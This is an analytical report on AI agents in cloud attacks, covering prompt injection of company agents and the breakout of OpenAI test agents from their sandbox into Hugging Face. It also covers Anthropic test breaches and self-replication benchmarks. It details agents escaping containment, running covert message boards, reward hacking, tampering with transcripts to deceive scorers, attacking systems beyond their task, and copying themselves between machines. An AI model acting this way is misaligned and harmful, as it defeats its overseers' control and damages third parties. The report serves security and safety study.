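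Microsoft could not establish how the attackers got the credentials. An employee of the victim had posted the secret for one identity in a public GitHub discussion. The post was later edited, but the secret remained in its edit history, where the attackers may have found it.

Microsoft's conclusion that AI was involved is also partly an inference, based on the timing, the overlapping use of sign-in tokens and the division of tasks between the two identities. These signs suggest automation, but a conventional script can also delete 100 storage accounts in parallel. The better evidence for an AI agent comes from Sysdig's earlier investigation of the group, which found attack code containing plain-language reasoning and retries that adapted to errors. An agent was therefore probably involved here too, but the evidence doesn't show which decisions it made.

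### How much the AI did

The main point of comparison is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions. Some of Claude's output was made up, including claims that it had working credentials.

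The estimate measures only the share of the work, and a person who does 10% of it can still choose the victim and decide what to steal. People seem to have stayed in charge in 2026, at least in the VAPOR PANDA campaign, where CrowdStrike found that a human operator steered the agents at key points.

The bigger change since 2025 is that attackers can now run such a campaign without relying on a company that could stop them. The 2025 attackers depended on Claude, so Anthropic could observe their activity and close their accounts. The ARTEX framework is free to download and can run on an open-weight model that no developer monitors. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded that ARTEX had made complex attacks possible for criminals with few resources.

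Amazon has some of the most direct evidence of what attackers' agents do. From 3 October to 5 November, it ran decoys that imitated the interfaces of popular AI models, and attackers' agents connected to them as if they were real. Because an agent sends its model the history of the task with each query, the requests contained records of the attackers' campaigns. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* summarises Amazon's conclusion that these operations ran for long periods, pursued several goals and needed very little human involvement. In the most significant campaign, the agents stole credentials for AI models and used that access to run the search for more credentials.

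These records show the agents' instructions and results, which Microsoft had to infer from timing in the Storm-3168 case. But they come only from attackers whose agents contacted a decoy, so they may overrepresent careless attackers. Amazon's two November reports also include failed attempts and one attack that used a zero-day. Playtech's *Hackerii chinezi și nord-coreeni folosesc inteligența artificială pentru a sparge sisteme informatice* reports that Amazon documented server takeovers in 11 minutes.

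### Old weaknesses, faster attackers

Most of the weaknesses in these cases are old. Microsoft writes that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques", and people have long leaked keys in public code. Attackers also used stolen identities to break into cloud accounts before ARTEX existed. Microsoft (2025) described a group that moved from a large enterprise's office network into its Azure accounts and carried out a ransomware attack in the cloud. In May 2026, two months before ARTEX appeared, Microsoft (2026) reported another breach in which an attacker used a compromised identity to gain access across a victim's cloud.

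Agents make these weaknesses quicker to exploit. A company that noticed a leaked key within a day might well have revoked it before an attacker found it, but a daily check is too slow against an agent that can find and use a key within five minutes. Agents also make it easier to keep trying, because they can go through dozens of variations overnight, while a human attacker has to decide whether a target is worth another afternoon. In a case from the security company Barracuda, an attack began with a cloud key that was no longer in use and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of human and AI attackers in real cloud accounts, so the size of the agents' advantage is unknown.

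The speed also makes agents easier to notice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote on 24 November that agentic attack frameworks "trade stealth for speed", generating heavy traffic and interacting with almost everything they find. Microsoft found that, by default, ARTEX does not try to hide its activity. A company that watches its sign-in logs should notice 2,900 failures a minute. But the centre warned that future frameworks might be built for stealth.

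Noise also matters less when an attacker starts with a valid key. The five-minute intrusion needed only a sign-in and some requests to a vault. By the time an analyst opens an alert about an unusual sign-in, the attacker may already have copied the secrets. The defender then has to replace every secret in the vault, not just the leaked key.

### Turning a company's own agent against it

An attacker without a credential or an attack framework can also get into a cloud account by hijacking an agent that already has access, usually through prompt injection, which places instructions in text the agent reads. The software around the model can label outside text to distinguish it from the user's request, and developers train models to ignore instructions in that text. This training makes models less likely to follow the instructions but can't rule it out, because nothing in a model strictly separates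 instructions from material it should only read.

Suppose a company has an agent that reads customer complaints and looks up orders in a cloud database. An attacker submits a complaint containing an instruction to retrieve all customer records and send them to an outside address. If the agent follows the instruction, the database receives a valid request from an identity with permission to make it, so the attacker gets the records without ever having that permission. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

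How much the attacker gains depends on what the agent can access. If the agent could look up only the order number in the complaint, the attack would expose very little. If it used an administrator's login, the same sentence could expose the whole account. An agent that can read records but can't send anything outside the company is also less useful to a thief, although it might still delete or change data.

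Coding agents are attractive targets because they run in systems that hold valuable keys. The flaw that Microsoft reported in June 2026 affected a version of Claude Code that runs automatically inside GitHub projects. Many projects use such automation to test and release software, and it holds the secrets needed for that work. On a public project, strangers can post comments and bug reports, so the same agent may read their text and be able to reach the project's secrets. Microsoft's researchers found the flaw themselves, so it shows that such an attack was possible, not that criminals had carried one out.

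Attackers can also place instructions where the agent will read them later. In tool poisoning, the attacker puts them in a tool the agent uses, for example in the tool description that the model reads. In memory poisoning, the agent saves malicious text to its memory and acts on it in a later session, when the original message may be gone. Microsoft's internal attack team saw this happen most often through email. Microsoft has also described AutoJack, a chain of flaws that could let a single web page run an attacker's code on the machine hosting an agent.

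Asking a person to approve risky actions helps less than you might expect. In Microsoft's tests, people ignored approval prompts, and in some cases a false policy planted in the agent's memory led it to bypass the approval step.

Malware has already used victims' AI tools to steal credentials. In August 2025 attackers spread malware called s1ngularity through tampered versions of Nx, a popular package for software developers. The malware looked for AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the infected machine, then used them to search for secrets with their usual restrictions loosened. About 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files leaked from 225 victims. The malware was already running on the machine and instructed the tools directly, so this was not prompt injection in the strict sense. Like prompt injection, though, it relied on the AI tools being able to read whatever their owners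 could.

In Microsoft's 2026 figures for attacks on AI systems running in Azure, malicious links made up 52% of the observed activity, followed by jailbreaks at 16%, abuse of tools and agents at 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials at 10%. Only some of this is hijacking. The person using a jailbreak to get round a model's restrictions, for example, is often its own user. Because the figures cover attacks on AI systems, the 10% for identities and credentials doesn't measure how serious a problem stolen keys are across the cloud. The victims in the five-minute case and the Storm-3168 attack lost data and storage through ordinary application accounts.

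## AI agents that attacked outside systems without being told to

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company behind a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and meant the test to stay inside a sandbox. No attacker had hijacked the agents or ordered the break-in. The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) called it the first significant autonomous AI hack.

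The main accounts of the incident rest on different evidence. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. A detailed timeline followed, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The disclosure and the timeline both draw on Hugging Face's records and on logs it recovered from a machine the agents had used. In August OpenAI published a technical report based on its internal records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had access to the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes before it acts. This text is the most direct evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

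### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark in which each agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack and prove success with a secret value called a flag. The agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and many ran for several days.

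About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

Many agents were given tasks that they couldn't solve, because some flaws give an attacker no way to take control of the program. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimated the share of such tasks at roughly 30 to 40%. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%. This second figure should be at least as high as the first, since every impossible task should also be unsolved. One possible reason it is lower is that models sometimes got the correct answer by a forbidden route. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, 93% came from those 198.

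An agent with an impossible task had good reason to look outside the sandbox. The flaws are in real, public software, so other versions of the program or a description of a working attack might be online. Hugging Face also hosts datasets from CyberGym, which shares many tasks with ExploitGym.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hoped records on Hugging Face would show how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face, in a timeline quoted by Schneier, concluded instead that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a reviewer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't earned. OpenAI had not set up such a reviewer, so the agents could have got full marks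 by submitting the calculated flags.

Wijk and colleagues' explanation is probably closer to the truth, because Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions. With about 700 agents involved, though, some may well have been after solutions. One of the files they took was a private 731 MB CyberGym archive.

### The message board and three missed warnings

The sandbox had no direct internet connection. To let agents install software, OpenAI gave them access to an internal package server, which fetched software from outside and kept copies. The agents shared one login, and the server didn't hide one user's activity from another. The agents ran on separate machines but weren't fully isolated, because they could all write to the same server.

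Agents began to exploit this gap in May, during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a protein database file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and then added their own. This required no hacking, because their login allowed them to write files.

By 26 May, partly by using information on this improvised message board, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

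On 26 June, agents used another unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' heavy use of the server crashed it late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had administrator-level control, and took the server offline. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new research work and blocked the flaws it knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

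OpenAI's technical response to the flaws it had found was reasonable, but it didn't deal with the communication between agents. OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The rebuilt server still let agents create folders, so they wrote messages in the folder names. The main message board started on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. More than 50 agents joined within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

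What an agent learns during a test run is normally lost to the others when the run ends, but the board kept these discoveries available. On 10 July, for example, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal some of its own credentials, and these were on the board 26 minutes later. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

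The agents also developed a rough division of labour. Some coordinated the work and assigned tasks, and others agreed to wait while another agent changed something they all relied on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the same coordinator. But the coordination often failed. For example, one agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

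### Which barriers failed

OpenAI's network isolation failed because the agents couldn't connect to the internet themselves but the package server could, and previously unknown flaws let them control what it fetched. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, so it went through the package server instead.

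The agents then needed a more convenient base outside OpenAI. They found a CyberGym application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had put online without requiring a login. They took over the customer's rented environment and ran much of the attack from there. Modal says the attack did not breach its own platform or isolation.

The agents got into Hugging Face using leaked credentials, as attackers did in several of the criminal cases. Users had publicly exposed these still-valid credentials, which let the agents upload datasets but gave them no access to the company's internal systems.

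That access came from the way Hugging Face processed uploads. Its workers are supposed to only read datasets, but flaws in the processing software let a specially made dataset expose a worker's files or run commands on it. The workers also held production credentials, so breaking into one gave the agents the credentials to access other systems.

Access controls inside Hugging Face then failed to contain the break-in. A compromised worker's service identity could read a secret belonging to the tool that managed access to the company's clusters (groups of machines run as a unit). In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters.

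Hugging Face kept its private code behind a virtual private network (VPN) that was meant to admit only approved machines. The agents found a valid VPN key among the cluster's secrets and used it to enrol the machine they had taken over at Modal as an approved machine. They then copied the four repositories. They also submitted a change to one private repository, but the change never reached the production software.

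Some safeguards worked. OpenAI describes a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that obtained a production machine's temporary credentials and tried to list other systems and read their secrets. The requests failed because the credentials covered only that machine and the work running on it. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software packages, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the benchmarks.

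It's hard to say how much further the agents would have gone. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Its timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that most of them happened on a single day.

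### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses language models to sort through security alerts. The company then used an open-weight model to analyse the logs, because commercial models had refused its forensic queries. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI didn't know the source of the attack either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later an alert warned OpenAI that something was misusing its cloud identities. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure, and they read 956 secrets from one of its cloud services. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model, from the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's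 storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July.

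OpenAI's monitoring didn't identify the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert came six days after that attack ended and was about a separate one. If the agents hadn't gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other agents. Part of the explanation is how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its result passes a check, which makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. If the check covers only the result, the model can earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

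OpenAI found examples in the research model's training. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test set-up, copied the hidden library and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface didn't allow this. It gave itself administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

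This kind of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing between agents both became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. These trends are good evidence that the model had learned the behaviour before the ExploitGym tests. However, OpenAI identified them after the incident by searching past records with its own methods, and nobody outside the company has repeated the analysis.

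The evidence that persistence contributed is weaker. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, but they also had more time to find it. A better test would give equally capable models the same amount of time and vary only how strongly their training rewarded persistence.

The tests also ran without several of the protections in OpenAI's products. The company had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents lacked the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial agents to stay within bounds. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding the ChatGPT software and its instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

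That is a large effect, even allowing for the result being OpenAI's own. It suggests that the models could follow such limits when the set-up stated them clearly. But the missing filters explain only why nothing stopped the agents, not why they tried to break out.

### A failure of containment or of aims

Many security specialists would see this mainly as a containment failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues for long-established precautions: isolating whatever runs code, limiting privileges and monitoring the credentials that programs use. Most of the facts about how the attack worked support this view. OpenAI gave its agents a shared login and left them a route out through a complicated piece of software, then restarted the tests two days after finding that the agents had taken control of that software. OpenAI also says its current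 chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Others think the models' aims were also at fault. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence). The strongest evidence comes from the agents' reasoning, where Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. The instructions were also clear, since the agents spent days looking for ways around them.

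Some agents also put the group ahead of their own tasks. Near the end of their runs, they set traps that would send information about the scorer to the board after they had submitted an answer. An agent that made a mistake could lose its own score, and it would no longer be running when the information arrived. In its reasoning, one agent described the work as altruistic.

At least 20% of the agents studied also showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% successfully tested a method that displayed one command while running another. The tests were small, and the agents always said they meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But human investigators rely on the same transcripts, so more extensive use of the method could have misled them too.

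A reader commenting on the Planned Obsolescence post offered a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating and hiding its actions helped it do so. This explains most of the cheating, but not why some agents risked their own scores. A researcher who spoke to Wijk and colleagues pointed out that the agents had learned during training to collaborate, which could explain those cases. Neither explanation requires the models to have been hostile to people or to have had a long-term plan. Even so, OpenAI's models pursued something other than what the company wanted, and knew they were breaking the rules.

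Agents could refuse to participate under the same test conditions, but they rarely did. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one that identified another agent's datasets as malicious and decided not to take part.

The containment view is right that a better sandbox would have prevented the breach. Outside a laboratory, though, a company that uses an agent to tidy files or handle customer service often gives it internet access and working credentials on purpose. The company can't rely on isolation alone, so it also needs the agent to stop at boundaries the agent could cross.

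The findings about motives call for some caution. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could redact non-public information. The broad findings are fairly secure because the researchers could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them, but the percentages are rougher.

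### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the earliest incidents were in April, and the models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index Python programmers use to install software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

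Anthropic's models had much less reason to think they were doing anything wrong. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, compares the two companies' disclosures and notes that Anthropic's prompt described the setting as an offline simulation. But the environment, which an outside company had supplied for hacking exercises, had live internet access. A model that believed the prompt could have attacked a real organisation while thinking it was following instructions in a harmless exercise.

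The agents in the OpenAI case had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet, whereas in Anthropic's case everyone assumed there was a barrier but none existed. The Anthropic incidents are therefore strong evidence of poor test preparation but weaker evidence about the models' aims. They would be more troubling if the models had noticed signs that their targets were real and carried on, but the false description in the prompt makes it hard to tell whether that happened.

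Better alignment training might not have prevented such a mistake, because even a well-behaved model can be misled about where it is running. A simple check for internet access before the test would have been more useful. Siddik recommends testing every outbound connection in advance and deciding who has authority to pause a run.

The two disclosures are part of a larger pattern. METR had already cited Anthropic's reports of agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR documented dozens more cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Most of the public evidence comes from companies reporting on themselves, so the number of incidents a company discloses may depend more on whether it looks for them and publishes them than on how safe its models are.

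### Unrequested attacks in government tests

The UK's AISI has come closest to measuring how often agents take unsanctioned actions. It counted 19 such actions in 122 runs of its cyber tests, spread over 10 runs (about 8%). If the actions had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 18 runs. This clustering suggests that an agent that had overstepped once was more likely to do so again, but it could also arise if a few of the tasks were especially likely to provoke such behaviour.

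In September AISI reported on a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in which everything, including the victims, was simulated. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked the model for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber filters were off for Astra, so the 29.2% figure doesn't apply to the product customers use.

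Astra's rate was more than four times as high, but the rate counts only completed attacks, so the gap may partly reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to break the rules. A more capable model would score higher even if both made the same number of attempts. For anyone who depends on the compromised software, though, the number of completed attacks is what matters.

In all of these cases, someone had already given the models a hacking task, so a company can't use the rates to predict how often an agent that organizes its files would attack something. The agent that altered an Australian gym's booking system shows that ordinary agents can overstep too, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

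How to interpret each result also depends on what the model believed about its surroundings. OpenAI's agents had reached the real internet and described the attack in their reasoning as out of scope. Anthropic's models had a prompt telling them that nothing outside the exercise was at stake. AISI's supply-chain test really was a simulation, and a model that suspected this might have attacked more freely than it would in a real company's network, or behaved better because it thought someone was watching. Researchers could separate these effects by running the same task several times and changing only whether the prompt describes the targets as real.

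## How cloud computing lets an AI attack grow and persist

During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a rented environment at Modal and ran much of the attack from there. This gave them a base outside the sandbox, but their models still ran at OpenAI, so the company could have stopped the agents by ending the tests. An attack is harder to end when the model runs on machines the defenders don't control, and harder still when the model can spread to new ones.

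### What extra machines add

Rented or stolen computing power lets an attacker run many copies of an agent at once, each working on a different target. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of renting hardware for a small but capable open-weight model at $1 to $2 an hour, so 100 copies would cost $2,400 to $4,800 a day.

Extra machines can also keep an attack going after someone stops one copy of the agent, but this depends on whether the attacker has copied the agent's model or only the program around it. The program is small and easy to move, but if 50 copies of it query one model through one customer account, the model's provider can stop them all by closing that account. A copy can keep running on its own only if it has its own model, which means moving a file that may be hundreds of gigabytes.

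Finally, an attack that brings in money or cloud credentials can use them to grow. Amazon's decoys recorded a small example of this, when attackers' agents stole access to AI models and used that access to look for more.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

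1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 83% after five attempts and 97% after ten. At the success rate of about 4.5% that CrowdStrike confirmed for VAPOR PANDA, an attacker needs about 15 targets for an even chance of getting into at least one.

The formula overstates the benefit of repeating an attack on one target, because attempts on the same target tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose an attack always works on 30% of networks and never works on the other 70%, which have fixed the flaw. For five attempts on a randomly chosen network, the formula gives an 83% chance of success, but the actual chance is 30%, the same as for one attempt. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same gaps in their knowledge. An attacker gains more by changing the model, the approach or the target than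 by repeating the same attack.

Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out. The attacker gets in within five attempts about 64% of the time, and further attempts can't raise this above 68%. If half of all failures alert the defender, the limit is 46%. These detection rates are only illustrative, but they show why an agent that is easy to detect can't rely on repeated attempts against a monitored network. Spreading the attempts over many organisations largely avoids this limit, because an alert at one company doesn't protect the next unless the first shares it quickly.

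### Tests of self-replication

An AI system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. AISI tests the skills this requires with its RepliBench benchmark, whose tasks include buying computing from a cloud provider and passing identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

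AISI ran the tests in a sandbox and simulated outside services such as payment processors where it could. It also tested each skill separately, whereas real self-replication requires all of them in sequence. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The models did best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on the new machines and keep their access.

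For these reasons, AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, and it had seen none try without being asked. A model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but AISI warns that even a perfect score on those tasks wouldn't show that a model could replicate or would try to.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade reported tests of the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into a particular server and install a working copy of an AI model and its agent software there. The servers were deliberately easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and stored a working login where an intruder could find it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered queries.

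| Model | Total runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
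| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Agents running on Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead, because the developers of Claude and GPT keep those model files to themselves. Partly because of refusals, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. But the Qwen models refused inconsistently, and Air and colleagues could get round their refusals by describing the task differently.

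Breaking in was often easier than leaving a working copy. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two, which fits AISI's finding that models struggled with the later steps. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, mostly overcame this difficulty, at least on easy targets. AISI's 2025 judgment is therefore weaker evidence about newer models, although neither set of tests included a defended network.

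An average success rate can be misleading when applied to a single model such as GPT-5.1. The six Claude and GPT models together succeeded in about 18% of runs without a refusal. By the repetition formula, a model with that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 85 attempts, but GPT-5.1 had no successes. Its true rate is probably below about 4%, though it may not be exactly zero.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there, and its copies then spread to machines in Finland and India. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, exploiting a different flaw at each stage, before the researchers stopped it. However, they had set up each machine with the address of the next target, so the agents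 never had to find one. Air and colleagues think that finding machines with suitable hardware and an exploitable flaw would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

For such an attack to grow, each copy must produce more than one further copy, on average, before someone stops it. At a 33% success rate, that takes just over three attempts per copy. At 6%, the rate for Qwen3.5-122B when the copies had to launch the next stage themselves, it takes about 17. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so three attempts might fit into an afternoon. Companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion in the 2024 figures that Air and colleagues cite. A copy on an unwatched machine could easily have enough time, provided it could find enough targets.

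Despite the rising scores, the two leading American developers now give self-replication less weight in their own safety rules. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI made self-replication a research topic that no longer affects whether the company releases a model. Anthropic dropped it from the capabilities that trigger one of its stricter sets of safeguards.

### What a self-sustaining attacker would need

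An AI would need more than the ability to copy itself to run attacks without people. A 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) describes systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Under the report's definition, a HACCA must at least be able to run an operation comparable to one by ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million.

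In addition to hacking skill, the report lists five abilities. The system would have to:

- set up and maintain the machines and software it runs on;
- coordinate its copies;
- obtain computing and money;
- avoid detection and shutdown;
- adapt to new obstacles, and perhaps improve its own abilities.

A criminal group or government directing such a system can do some of this itself, for example by renting machines or restoring copies after a shutdown. A system on its own needs all five abilities, so excellent hacking skills wouldn't help enough if it couldn't pay for its computing. OpenAI's agents on the message board showed some ability to coordinate, but they didn't have to support themselves.

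The report judges that AI systems couldn't yet do all this, and its rough guess is that they might between 2028 and 2030. These dates are estimates of when models could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a human expert a month of working time, counted as about 192 hours. For software tasks, the estimate starts from a task length of 6 hours and 34 minutes and doubles it every seven months, which gives late 2028. For hacking tasks, it starts from 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025 and doubles that every eight months, which gives the second quarter of 2030.

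The second date now looks too late, because AISI has since shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. With that figure, the same calculation gives spring 2028. The newer estimate is for tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, so combining it with the earlier calculation gives only an approximate date.

The wait may also be longer. A month-long task in a test may be easier than a month-long intrusion, where one mistake can alert the defender. Time horizons are also much shorter when higher reliability is required. The model with a horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes at 50% reliability managed only 55 minutes at 80%. Time horizons don't directly measure some of the necessary abilities, such as staying hidden for months, and the slowest of these to improve could hold back the whole system.

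The report describes an uncontrolled HACCA as a more speculative danger than deliberate use by states and criminals, but possibly a more serious one. It predicts that early systems that escaped control would struggle to cover their costs and might soon fail. A later system would still have to keep pursuing the same goals and resist its developer's attempts to shut it down. But there might be little warning before a system could support itself, and little time to stop it afterwards.

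Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, are mainly concerned with loss of control over AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a military. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and identified independent decision-making as the weakest capability. They thought AI tools could already handle most other stages of an attack, so the main remaining problem was combining them. Models have since completed AISI's 32-step range, which suggests that this gap has narrowed, at least on undefended networks.

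Dubber and Lazar argue that states have strong reasons to build such agents even before they can test them fully. A state can coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel or water. An agent that retaliates automatically could also deter an attack meant to destroy a government's ability to respond. That deterrent may appeal to countries that can't afford nuclear weapons.

One argument about loss of control relies on a contrast between software and physical weapons. A rogue armed drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software can copy itself and has no such supply chain. The HACCA report disputes the claim about supply chains, comparing computing to food for a living organism. An agent can't do anything without computing, so it does have a supply chain, although it might be able to steal the computing it needs.

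### Hardware, bills and suspended accounts

The HACCA report estimates that the first capable system might initially need tens to hundreds of Nvidia H100s, a type of chip used in AI data centres. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two, so 100 would cost $180,000 to $288,000 a month. A group with $1 million could rent that many for three to six months if it spent money on nothing else. The cost would rule out most small criminals, unless they stole the computing power.

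The limit will probably weaken over time. The HACCA report cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. The Qwen3.6-27B results already show that a model can replicate between easy targets using a single data-centre chip, but not that such a small model could run a long campaign against a defended network.

Most computers are also unsuitable as hosts. Ordinary malware fits in a few megabytes and runs on almost any machine, but the AI model Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs powerful graphics chips. Air and colleagues note that few servers reachable from the internet have these chips. An attacker can instead run the model elsewhere and send instructions to the target, but a defender who finds that connection can block it.

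Moving and running a large model leaves signs, such as a huge file transfer and a sudden rise in the use of expensive chips. These should stand out on an ordinary office network, but they are much harder to notice at a company that trains or runs AI models, which is also where an attacker would find suitable hardware.

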